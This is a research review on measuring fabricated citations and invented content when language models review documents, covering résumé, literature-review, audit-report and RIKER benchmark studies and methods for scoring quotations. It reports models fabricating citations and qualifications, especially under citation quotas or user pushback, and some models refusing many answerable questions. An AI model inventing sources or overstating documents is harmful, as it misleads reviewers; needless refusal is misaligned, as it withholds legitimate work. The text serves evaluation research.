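The first two columns have different units and can't be subtracted, so a count gives a better comparison. Before correction, the 60 rewritten résumés contained 47 claims to qualifications on Takano's lists of missing items. At least 27 of these were the single qualification that the job description had requested. This suggests that asking for a qualification makes a model more likely to invent it, but the requested and unrequested items were different, and models may have been more likely to invent some of the requested ones anyway. A test could rule this out by including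 the same certification in one job description and omitting it from the other.

The most effective traps were close to the candidate's real experience. For example, the model turned marketing experience into experience in employer-branding strategy. A trap in the request may therefore work best when the document contains something similar to what the user requests, but not the same.

The human checkpoint tested human review under favourable conditions. Takano was the only reviewer, had a list of every fact in the original résumé and followed a protocol that ended with a check of the job requirements. That check probably explains why so few requested qualifications remained. Still, Takano removed only 54.5 percent of the new unsupported claims. A recruiter without the list of facts would probably remove fewer.

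Claude Fable 5, a newer model, claimed the requested qualification in only 10.5 percent of cases with the ordinary prompt, but 90.0 percent of its résumés still had some unsupported finding. It rewrote only 20 résumés. Asking a model to improve a résumé invites exaggeration, unlike asking whether the candidate holds a certification, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a model reviewing documents.

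### Requiring a citation for every point

A request can also set a citation quota, such as at least one citation per point. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) studied what models do when their sources can't fill the quota. The researchers gave a model four real research papers and asked for a literature review on six subtopics, with at least one citation for each. None of the papers covered the last two subtopics.

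One set of instructions let the model draw on any literature. The other restricted it to the four papers and told it to mark unsupported subtopics with a visible placeholder. A program then checked every cited identifier against the public record of the cited paper's authors and date.

| Model | Instructions | Fabricated citations | Uncovered subtopics marked as gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Any literature | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
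| GPT-4o mini | Four papers, mark gaps | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Any literature | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Four papers, mark gaps | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

When the models could use any literature, GPT-4o mini wrote about the uncovered subtopics without citing anything, despite the quota. GPT-5.2 added citations from memory, of which 41 were accurate and 34 were fabricated. Seven of the fabricated citations used identifiers that did not exist, and the other 27 attached the wrong author or year to a real identifier.

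Jha and colleagues conclude that the more capable model fabricates more because it tries harder to meet the quota. That is plausible for these two models, but both sets of instructions included the quota, so the experiment can't show that it caused the fabrication. Testing this would require running the same task without the quota.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-OSS-20B either for exactly three DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, or for up to three with permission to give none. With permission, about 75 percent of responses gave no DOI and expressed uncertainty. When three were required, 25 to 35 percent gave exactly three. The requirement seems to have led the model to attempt citations it would otherwise have withheld. However, the stricter prompt also banned expressions of uncertainty, and the scoring did not check whether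 the DOIs were real.

Pressure can also come after the model has abstained. In a further test, Jha and colleagues had a user reply that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o mini then cited a forbidden or fabricated source for 26 of 36 uncovered subtopics, although only four of its citations were fabricated. GPT-5.2 did so for two of 24, fabricated none, and mostly asked the user to supply suitable papers. In document review, a user who rejects "not in the document" and tells the model to look again creates similar pressure. A benchmark that ends after the first answer would not detect its effect.

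### Evidence from the wrong case

A reviewing model often receives evidence that a search step has selected, and some of it may be irrelevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how a model handles irrelevant evidence by giving Qwen 2.5 7B evidence from the wrong case. The model wrote audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. With each passage, it received a set of evidence entries and an instruction to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding.

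The entries came from tools that recorded a second small language model's internal activity as it read the passage. The tools gave some of the patterns readable labels, such as "transparency". In the shuffled condition, the entries came from a different passage, with no notice of this in the prompt.

The auditing model cited almost as much irrelevant evidence as genuine evidence, with an average of 9.65 citations per report in the shuffled condition and 10.13 in the matched one. Yoo's reviewers found that 39 of the 60 reports in the shuffled condition were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

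The matched evidence was not very good either. A label such as "transparency" could seem to fit almost any AI policy, and reviewers found more misuse with matched internal evidence than with excerpts from the passage itself. Yoo also tested only one small auditing model. A closer test for document review would supply clauses from another supplier's policy. A model might reject those clauses more easily, especially if they named the other supplier, but it might also cite the 48-hour deadline in them.

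### What each design isolates

These tests all put pressure on a model through its instructions or inputs, but none isolates that pressure completely.

| Test | What changes | Explanations it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Alrajeh's false premises | Whether the named article is the right one | Agreement with the user, or ignorance of the law |
| Dandapani and colleagues' false premises | One detail of the premise | Acceptance of the premise, or a failed search |
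| Takano's job descriptions | Whether the description requests the missing item | The request, or the appeal of that particular item |
| Jha and colleagues' drafts | The rules on sources and gaps | Permission to leave a gap, or the ban on other sources |
| Yoo's shuffled evidence | The case that the evidence comes from | Indifference to relevance, or labels too vague to judge |

A test for document review could avoid most of these problems by keeping the policy, criterion and answer form the same and changing only the request. It would also need the control copy, to show whether demanding citations also helps the model find clauses that exist.

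### Whether an instruction to abstain only moves the errors

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to abstain when the document lacks the answer. This could reduce fabrications by making the model better at telling whether content is present, or just by making it abstain more often on everything, which would replace fabrications with misses.

In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain raised the abstention rate of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 0 to 100 percent. All 100 questions required abstention, so a program that always abstained would have scored just as well. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could recognize when to abstain.

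The Paper Pilot results are more informative, because the number of legitimate citations can be calculated from them. Each draft had four permitted papers to cite. GPT-5.2 cited all four in every draft under both sets of instructions, so the rules removed its fabrications without removing any legitimate sources. GPT-4o mini cited 120 of a possible 120 under the looser rules and 108 under the stricter ones, a drop of 10 percent. These figures count papers rather than findings, so a model could still have marked a gap where a paper did cover the subtopic.

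The rewritten résumés also kept more of the original facts with Takano's guardrail (99.2 percent) than without it (97.6 percent). *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where hints that a problem might be unsolvable reduced invented solutions, while models rarely gave up on solvable problems. The most specific hint, which named the source of the difficulty, appeared only with unsolvable problems, so its effect on solvable ones is unknown.

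The World Bank evaluation shows that one model can decline far more unanswerable questions than another while wrongly declining answerable ones at about the same rate. GPT-5 declined about 50 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than Apertus did. On 189 questions that a single document answered, GPT-5 wrongly declined 4.8 percent and Apertus 4.5 percent. These rates may leave out some cases in which a model missed an answer in the documents. When Apertus answered that the documents did not record the approval of a project in Sierra Leone, although one of them recorded a $50 million grant, Dandapani and colleagues classed the response as a wrong answer rather than a refusal.

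Some models hallucinate less but refuse more answerable questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but refused 56.77 percent of the answerable ones. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in RefusalBench.

Allowing a model to abstain may also have little effect. When Usman's form allowed "insufficient evidence", Claude Sonnet 4.6 still invented a reaction in 90 percent of trials, compared with 98 percent when it answered in prose. Alrajeh's prompt offered a similar option, but the models still fabricated citations for almost half of the Saudi traps. Jha and colleagues also named the permitted sources and required a visible mark for each gap, which may explain their better results.

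The evidence suggests that a specific instruction can reduce fabrication with few added misses, at least for some models, but none of these experiments tested it on contracts or policies. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place, and always allows the model to abstain. A benchmark builder could adapt this design to document review by running the control and trap copies of each policy with and without the instruction.

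As with near misses, the results would need to be weighted by how often content is absent in real reviews. Suppose an instruction lowers the fabrication rate from 30 to 10 percent and raises the miss rate from 5 to 8 percent. In a review where 90 of 100 criteria have matching content, it would prevent two fabrications and add 2.7 misses. The instruction could still be worthwhile, because a supplier wrongly told that its policy lacks a deadline can point to the clause, while nobody may think to question a deadline the model invented.

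## Establishing what a document does not contain

A benchmark can count a citation as fabricated only if its answer key correctly records that the document lacks the cited content. One quotation is enough to prove that a policy sets a customer deadline, but to prove that it sets none, someone has to read the whole document, including the definitions, footnotes and annexes, and rule out every wording that would count as one.

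Mistakes about absence are also harder to notice. If an annotator cites the wrong section for a deadline, anyone can open that section and see the error. If the annotator overlooks a deadline in Annex B and records it as absent, a reviewer reading the answer key has no reason to check Annex B. A model that finds the deadline and cites it correctly is then penalized for fabrication.

Suppose a share *e* of the "absent" labels are wrong. Let *f* be the model's true fabrication rate and *h* the share of the overlooked passages that it finds. The benchmark will report a fabrication rate of

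(1 − *e*)*f* + *eh*.

If 3 percent of the passages labeled absent are actually in the documents, a model that fabricates 2 percent of the time and finds 95 percent of those overlooked passages gets a reported fabrication rate of 4.8 percent, because its correct citations are counted as fabrications. A model that fabricates just as often but finds only half of the overlooked passages gets 3.4 percent. Wrong labels therefore raise the reported rate more for models that are better at finding passages, and they distort the results most for models that rarely fabricate.

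Rechecking labels is slow. To be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the "absent" labels are wrong, a builder has to reread the documents behind about 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. Builders have therefore looked for ways to know what a document lacks before anyone reads it.

### Writing the facts before the documents

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) introduced RIKER, a benchmark that generates its documents from a database. A program first fills the database with people, companies, dates and amounts, and records which clauses each document has and lacks. It then produces the documents from templates, varying the tone, section order, optional clauses and standard wording. No language model writes the text, so none can add an unrecorded fact.

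The documents are commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and employee evaluations. The same people appear across them, so an agent who closed a lease can also appear in field reports and in an evaluation. Some questions therefore span documents, such as how many leases a landlord has, and the program answers these by querying the database. In the first study, about half of the questions concerned a single document, 40 percent combined several, and 10 percent asked for something the documents did not contain.

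Some questions about absent content name a person or company that appears in none of the documents. The program takes these names from the unused part of the list that supplied the names in the documents, so they look equally plausible. Others ask for an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The right answer is "unknown" or "not applicable", and a program marks the answers.

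The question about the pet deposit is closer to document review, because the lease exists and other leases in the same batch may mention such a deposit. But Roig's fabrication rate combines both kinds of question, so it might not show that a model rejects unknown names but invents missing clauses. RIKER also grades only the answers and does not require the model to say where in the documents they came from.

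The database guarantees only the facts it records. If a template's standard wording required an extra month's deposit for every animal, the database would still list the lease as having no pet deposit. Someone has to check the templates for such wording, which is far less work than checking every document.

### RIKER's fabrication rates

In a larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models received up to 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents. A token is a word or part of a word, and 32,000 tokens is roughly 24,000 English words. Roig ran each configuration eight times at each of four temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that selected models achieved at any temperature.

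| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

At the shortest length, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the questions about absent content, and Granite 4.0 H Tiny, the worst, invented answers to 78 percent. These rates are for each model's best temperature, which a user wouldn't know in advance.

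All 11 models tested at all three lengths fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, though seven of 26 models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Roig stresses that no model's fabrication rate stayed below 10 percent at 200,000 tokens, but this is partly because only two of the seven models below 10 percent at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6, were tested at that length. Those two had identical rates at 32,000 tokens and very different ones at 200,000, so a company that tested only short documents would not have found that GLM 4.6 fabricates much more than Qwen3 Next on long ones.

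Length may not be the only cause, because the longer inputs also contained more documents. In the first study, the number of leases rose from 10 to 60, so a model asked about a deposit missing from one lease had many more deposits in other leases that it could report by mistake. One long policy might cause fewer errors than 60 similar leases of the same total length. Adding irrelevant text to a fixed set of leases would separate the effect of length from that of the number of documents.

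Temperature mattered much less. Roig compared 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. A temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most likely next token, gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of them, and one of the three higher temperatures did so in the other 48. If temperature had no effect, one of the three higher temperatures would give the lowest rate about three-quarters of the time, so the count favours zero, if anything, although Roig treats it as evidence against the common advice to use zero. At long lengths, models at zero more often repeated themselves until they hit the output limit. GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59 percent of responses at zero and 0.05 percent at the highest temperature.

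How well a model found facts did not predict how often it fabricated them when they were missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.5 and 90.2 percent on questions that a single document answered, but their fabrication rates were 3.4 and 49.5 percent. Model size was also a poor predictor. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the 70-billion-parameter version fabricated more than both the 8-billion and the 405-billion versions.

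The two RIKER studies also show that a benchmark needs many questions about absent content. The first study had only about 11 at the shortest length, and Qwen3 Next fabricated answers 40.9 percent of the time. The second used many more, and the model's rate was 7.04 percent. The first study had run the same questions eight times, which made its figure look more reliable than it was.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with another method. The tests took place around the end of 2025 and included no proprietary models, so the rates are weak evidence about today's leading models.

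### Removing the source and asking again

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, asked the same questions with the relevant content present and then absent, which RIKER does not do. They tested Munin, a research assistant that answers questions from a laboratory's own collection of papers, on 50 multiple-choice biology questions that each depend on one source paper in the collection. Munin answered each question twice, once with the full collection and once with a copy that lacked the 49 source papers. The team switched off internet access so that Munin could not find the missing papers online.

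| Result | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained with the paper present | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Abstained with the paper removed | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Correct with the paper present | 32 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Of these, abstained after removal | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Of these, still correct after removal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Of these, wrong after removal | 3 | 1 | 0 |

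The scoring program could not classify the other two gpt-oss-20b responses. With all three models, the system abstained far more often when the paper was removed, so it was responding to the missing evidence. But it also abstained on 30 to 42 percent of the questions when the paper was present, so part of Qwen3.8's 92 percent abstention rate comes from a general tendency to abstain.

The five answers that were still correct cast doubt on the answer key, because removing a paper does not prove that its result is gone from the collection. Another paper in the collection may report the same result, in which case the answer was properly supported. The model may also have remembered the result or guessed. The three models got 34 to 41 percent of a larger set of these questions right with no documents.

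Even removing the source completely was difficult. Munin searches papers through more than one index, and the team's removal procedure at first missed a passage index they had added later, so the withheld papers remained searchable until someone noticed. Fischer and colleagues now confirm before every run that all 49 papers are in the original collection and none are in the copy.

The results describe the whole system, including Munin's instructions. When Munin reads a paper, it must quote the sentence that supports its answer or report that it found nothing. The same models might abstain less without that rule.

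### Asking about papers that do not exist

Fischer and colleagues also asked Munin about 100 papers that do not exist. They made up a DOI for each of 80 papers and confirmed with the official registry that it did not exist. They described the other 20 by title and claim. This time Munin could search the web.

It is easy to prove that something is absent from a registry, because a registry is a complete list. A document review benchmark can use a policy's list of sections in the same way. If the policy ends at Section 8, the benchmark can ask about Section 9.4, and the list shows that no such section exists. There is no complete list of what the policy says, so this method can test for invented passages but not for near misses.

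Munin correctly refused 98 times with Qwen3.6, 100 times with Qwen3.8 and at least 72 times with gpt-oss-20b, which often ended its turn without an answer. The team reports that none of the 300 responses presented a real paper from the collection as the fabricated one. This result is somewhat uncertain because the scoring program looked for a phrase that marks a refusal, and 13 of Qwen3.8's 100 refusals also cited a real paper. The team read only four of those 13 to see whether the model had offered the paper as related work or as the answer. A reviewing model that wrote "not in the document, see Section 4.1" would pass the same check, whether or not it was citing Section 4.1 as the source of the deadline.

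### Expert judgement

Many criteria can't be checked against a database or registry, because someone has to judge whether the text is good enough. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts to judge whether technical documentation complied with the EU AI Act. The benchmark contains 120 excerpts about fictional AI systems in eight fields, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act, which cover matters such as record keeping and human oversight.

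GPT-4.1 mini wrote the excerpts in three steps. It described an AI system, planned whether and how the system would breach the chosen article, and then wrote documentation to fit the plan. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches. Unlike a RIKER template, a language model may depart from its plan, for example by mentioning a safeguard it was supposed to leave out. The plan was therefore not a reliable answer key, and the team used experts' ratings instead.

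Six experts, who were law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts, with three rating each one. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. One credit-scoring excerpt received a 1 and two 5s. Much of the disagreement came from one habitually strict annotator and one habitually lenient one, and leaving both out would have raised alpha to about 0.79.

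The team then gave ten models the same task and compared their ratings with the experts' median, using a weighted Cohen's kappa, which also runs up to 1 and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Scores ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. This doesn't show that Gemini judged better than the experts, because the two statistics are different and it is easier to agree with the median of three people than with each of them.

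Five of the ten models rated the excerpts as more compliant, on average, than the experts' median and five as less compliant, but the largest biases were towards compliance. o3 mini rated 54.2 percent of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and 1.7 percent lower. Asking GPT-4o for harsh criticism reduced its bias towards compliance but made its ratings less accurate overall.

AIReg-Bench measures compliance, which is a broader judgement than whether a passage is present. Two experts can agree that a document doesn't specify how long the supplier keeps its logs and still disagree about whether that breaches the Act. Agreement on presence alone should be higher but still imperfect, especially when the text only partly meets the criterion.

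### Partial and implied content

Of the experts' 360 compliance ratings in AIReg-Bench, 65 were a 3, the middle of the scale. If the only options had been "present" and "absent", the experts would have had to choose one in those cases. In a test of fabricated citations, an answer key with only those two options would count some reasonable findings as fabrications.

It is safer to give annotators more labels and use only clear cases of absence as trap items. The following rules would suit the criterion about a deadline for notifying customers of a breach.

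| Text in the policy | Label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "We notify customers promptly" | Absent | Accept a finding that quotes "promptly" and says there is no time limit |
| "We notify customers in Europe within 48 hours" | Partial | Keep out of the fabrication rate, and check whether the finding mentions the restriction |
| "We notify customers within the period required by law" | Incorporated by reference | Accept the reference, and reject a number of hours that the policy doesn't give |
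| "We notify customers and regulators at the same time", with a 72-hour deadline for regulators elsewhere | Present | Require citations to both passages |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong because neither sentence gives a customer deadline, but the two together set one. An annotator who searches for "customers" and "hours" in the same sentence will miss it. The regulator deadline, a near miss in other versions of the policy, is part of the right answer here. A useful rule is to count implied content as present only if it follows from the document alone, without assuming what such policies usually say.

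Two annotators should search each document independently and record where they looked. They will usually tend to miss the same passages, because a deadline placed inside a definition, for example, is hard for anyone to find. If each misses 10 percent of relevant passages, both will therefore usually miss the same one more often than the 1 percent of cases expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Models that check items, as in RefusalBench, can also make the same mistakes as each other.

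### Keeping test items out of training data

Even a correct answer key loses its value once models have trained on the items, because a model that remembers a trap item can abstain without reading the document. Muhamed and colleagues therefore argued for making new items at each round of testing. Memory can also cause false citations when the documents are public. If a benchmark builder deletes a clause from a well-known contract, a model that saw the original in training may supply the clause from memory. The citation is still false for the edited contract, but the test has measured memory as well as reading.

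Developers can search their training data for copies of a test and remove them, but this search misses reworded copies. Roig cites work in which a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4's scores after training on paraphrased test questions.

A benchmark that can generate new documents does not need to keep its old ones secret. RIKER can produce a new set of leases with different names and amounts, and change which leases lack a pet clause, so memorised answers to the old set are useless. Roig warns that this works only if the templates and lists of names are varied enough. Even then, a model trained on thousands of RIKER leases could learn where the pet clause normally appears and abstain when it is missing. Its RIKER score would rise, but it would be no better at recognising what a supplier's policy leaves out. Testing the model on templates kept out of every published set would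 help to reveal this.

New items also have to be about as hard as the old ones. Roig tested four models on four separately generated sets of documents. The overall accuracy of the two best models varied by only 1.5 percentage points, while that of the weakest varied by 6.1. Fabrication rates can be less stable. Across four sets of questions about the same documents, each with 150 questions about absent content, Qwen3-235B's rate ranged from 11.2 to 18.5 percent. It is therefore better to compare models on the same new set than to compare scores from different sets.

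### Synthetic or real documents

Synthetic documents give the most reliable labels, but how far the results apply to real documents is uncertain. Roig argues that a system that can't extract known facts from RIKER's synthetic documents will fail on real ones, though success on RIKER doesn't guarantee success on real ones. The first claim is too strong, because a model might confuse 60 nearly identical leases and still handle one ordinary policy well.

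A language model can write more natural text than a template can, but with less certainty about what the text does not contain. Marino and colleagues' experts gave the AIReg-Bench excerpts a median plausibility of 4 out of 5. The team needed longer prompts to achieve this, because its early, shorter ones had produced obvious and unrealistic violations. The experts also judged whether each excerpt resembled something a large company might give an assessor, which is a weaker test than comparing it with real documentation. Marino and colleagues found almost no real documentation, probably because companies keep it confidential.

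Real documents contain cross-references, inconsistent terms and odd headings that the designer of a document generator may not think to include. Experts have labelled public collections such as the CUAD contracts, but those contracts may be in training data, and the accuracy of their "absent" labels depends on how thoroughly someone searched. Altering real documents is a compromise between using them unchanged and generating new ones. For example, a benchmark builder who plants errors in published papers knows about those errors but not about any that were already there.

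A benchmark could use generated documents to measure fabrication rates precisely and a smaller set of real ones to check whether the models rank in the same order. The labels on the real set can start out imperfect, because a wrong "absent" label raises a model's fabrication rate only when the model claims that the content is present. Annotators can therefore read the passage behind each apparent fabrication before counting it. This is much less work than rereading every document, and when a passage does contain the content, they can correct the label for all the models. If the annotators and every model overlooked a deadline, this check won't reveal it, and the benchmark will keep counting the models' abstentions as correct.

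## Scoring a citation

A program can score a model's verdicts against a reliable answer key, but scoring its citations takes three checks: whether the cited section or quotation exists, whether it appears at the cited location, and whether it supports the finding.

Suppose Section 5.2 in the near-miss copy of the second supplier's policy reads "The supplier notifies regulators within 72 hours of confirming a breach". A model that wrongly claims the policy sets a deadline for notifying customers could try to support the claim in several ways.

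| Citation offered for a customer deadline | Exists | Right location | Supports the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9.4 | No | | |
| Section 5.2, "The supplier notifies customers within 72 hours of confirming a breach" | No | | |
| Section 3.1, with the real sentence about regulators | Yes | No | No |
| Section 5.2, with the real sentence about regulators | Yes | Yes | No |

A program can compare text to check that a cited passage exists and that its location is correct, but someone has to read the passage to check that it supports the claim. A wrong location is often a minor fault. If a model quotes the 48-hour sentence from the control copy and labels it Section 3.1, it has still found the deadline, and a reader can search for the quoted words. A benchmark should therefore report wrong locations separately from fabricated citations.

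A bare section number passes the existence check too easily, so a benchmark should also require a quotation. References to outside sources, such as court decisions, need a database lookup instead.

### Matching a quotation to the text

An exact character search alone can miss accurate quotations, because a PDF may use curly quotation marks where the model types straight ones, or break a sentence across two lines. Zhang, Chen and colleagues dealt with this in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), where they asked 14 models to answer questions from four medical guidelines and support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. The procedure below uses their matching rules but adds a search of the rest of the document and a final step for near matches.

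1. Normalise the quotation and the document in the same way. Convert the characters to one Unicode form, make everything lower case, replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, reduce each run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and delete reference markers, bullets and table markup.
2. Look for the quotation in the cited section. If it is there, it passes the existence and location checks.
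3. If it isn't, look in the rest of the document. A match there means that the passage exists but the location is wrong.
4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it at that point and look for the pieces in their original order. Zhang and colleagues ignore pieces shorter than ten characters and require at least two longer ones.
5. If nothing matches, find the most similar passage and calculate how similar it is. Below a chosen threshold, record an invented passage. Above it, have a person compare the two texts.

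The last step is fuzzy matching. A common measure of similarity is

2*M* / *T*,

where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in the two texts, so identical texts score 1. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges how new a research paper's contributions are. It builds its quotation check on this measure and accepts a quotation if a confidence score exceeds 0.6.

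A threshold like that would accept some of the most serious errors in a contract. Suppose a policy reads "The supplier shall notify affected customers within 48 hours of confirming a breach" and the model quotes it with "72" instead of "48". Each version has 13 words and 12 of them match, so the similarity is 24/26, or 0.92. Adding "not" before "notify" gives 0.96, although it reverses the commitment. A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because one wrong number in a 50-word quotation only lowers the score to 0.98.

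If the program also required numbers and negative words to match exactly, it would catch both of these errors, but it would still accept the invented sentence in the table above, which replaces "regulators" with "customers" and scores 0.91. Fuzzy matching is useful for finding the passage a person should check, but a match alone shouldn't be enough to approve a quotation.

Counting every failed match as a fabrication is also a mistake. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions from research articles, giving an excerpt, a source and line numbers for each claim. It searched for the excerpts, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the unmatched ones into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. The table gives the results for four of the models.

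| Model | Word for word on the cited lines | Word for word anywhere in the source | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 77.0% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 49.7% | 14.5% |

About a fifth of GPT-5.4's excerpts failed the strictest match, mostly because the model shortened them with ellipses, but under 1 percent were fabrications. Gemini's sorting agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 excerpts, so the smallest figures in the last column are rough. Citations to nonexistent sources were rare, at 2.1 percent for Mistral Small and 0.5 percent or less for the other models.

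Mistral Small also paraphrased about 23 percent of its excerpts. A faithful paraphrase in quotation marks misquotes the document but doesn't mislead the reader about what the document requires. A benchmark can count such a paraphrase as a formatting failure or as an invented passage, but the rule has to be set before testing, because counting paraphrases as invented would more than double Mistral Small's invention rate.

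### Real quotations that do not support the finding

The existence and location checks catch the invented sentence about customers but, because they ignore the finding, pass the real one about regulators.

In the medical guideline test, all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the string check, but a judge model rated only 244 of the 645 claims they accompanied as fully supported. It rated 399 as partially supported and two as unsupported. The failure rate is 62 percent if partial support counts as a failure and 0.3 percent if it counts as a success.

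In one partly supported claim, the model wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation included the recommendation to counsel the patient and the dose, but not the week. Adding details that were not in the quotation was by far the most common fault. Other faults included changing "should" to "must" and applying advice for diabetic patients to everyone.

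Many of the missing details were in guideline sections that the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search those sections for better evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore came from quoting too little of the guidelines rather than from making medical claims they didn't support. A prompt that told models to support every point improved most of their scores.

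For document review, the simplest rule is to list what each criterion requires. A citation for a customer deadline has to show both that the supplier notifies customers and that it does so within a stated time. "We notify customers" fails because it gives no time limit, and the sentence about regulators fails because it is not about customers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives a judge model similar instructions for checking legal citations. The judge must confirm that the quoted words are on the cited pages, then reject the citation if those pages cover the same topic but do not support the specific claim.

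### Overstatement and invention in a newsroom test

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied the errors language models make when people ask ordinary questions about a set of documents. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about banning TikTok in the United States, and asked five questions ranging from very broad to very specific. Of the 40 responses they scored, 12 (30 percent) contained at least one error.

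Most of the errors were overstatements. For example, a tool presented a senator's opinion as uncontested fact, or described an article's intended audience when the article didn't indicate it. Several errors involved fabricated quotations. A string check would have caught those and missed the overstatements, but the study doesn't report an exact count of either.

The study is also too small to rank the tools. NotebookLM made errors in 2 of 15 responses. The paper gives 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, but these two figures seem to be swapped, because ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents per project and so produced 10 responses. The error counts also suggest a swap. Faulty responses contained an average of 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If Gemini had six faulty responses and ChatGPT had four, the total is 36 errors, which fits the paper's statement that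 the five most serious errors were 14 percent of all errors.

Gemini's figure was 6 of 15. If Gemini and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap this large between them would arise by chance about one time in five. One author did all the annotation, and the tests took place in July and August 2025, so the study is better evidence about the kinds of error than about current rates.

### Three rates with different denominators

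A benchmark with trap and control items can report three basic rates:

- fabrication rate = trap items where the model claims the content is present ÷ all trap items
- miss rate = control items that the model reports as absent ÷ all control items
- false-citation share = false citations ÷ all citations that the model gives

Composite scores such as Strict Attributed Accuracy and the Risk Direction Index combine such counts. In the following example, two models each review 100 trap items and 100 control items, and give one citation each time they claim the content is present.

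| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Traps: claims the content is present | 10 | 4 |
| Controls: reports the content as absent | 5 | 30 |
| Controls: right verdict, good citation | 87 | 65 |
| Controls: right verdict, false citation | 8 | 5 |
| Fabrication rate | 10% | 4% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 30% |
| False-citation share | 18 of 105 (17.1%) | 9 of 74 (12.2%) |

Model B looks better on two of the three rates, but it misses almost a third of the content. The false-citation share also depends on how often content is absent. Let *q* be the share of criteria with absent content, *f* the fabrication rate, *m* the miss rate, and *w* the share of correct "yes" verdicts that have a false citation. The false-citation share is then

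[*qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)*w*] / [*qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)].

For Model A, this gives 17.1 percent when half the content is absent, as in the test. If only a tenth is absent, it gives 9.5 percent, although the model is no more reliable.

A model can also lower its false-citation share by adding easy citations. If it cites the right passage three times for each correct finding and a wrong passage once for each wrong one, the share falls while the number of wrong findings stays the same. The score also depends on the rule for attaching citations to claims. Zhang and colleagues found citations for 49.6 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's claims when each citation covered only the nearest claim, and for 86.3 percent when it could cover up to five claims, because the model tended to put its citations at the end of the answer.

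The share of documents with an error can be much higher than the share of sentences with one. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error in 31.3 percent of medical notes drafted from consultations by AI scribes. It cites another study that found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of note sentences. The first figure is about 21 times the second, but the two are compatible. If each sentence had an independent 1.47 percent chance of an error, 31 percent of 25-sentence notes would contain at least one. If the errors were concentrated in a few notes, fewer notes would contain one.

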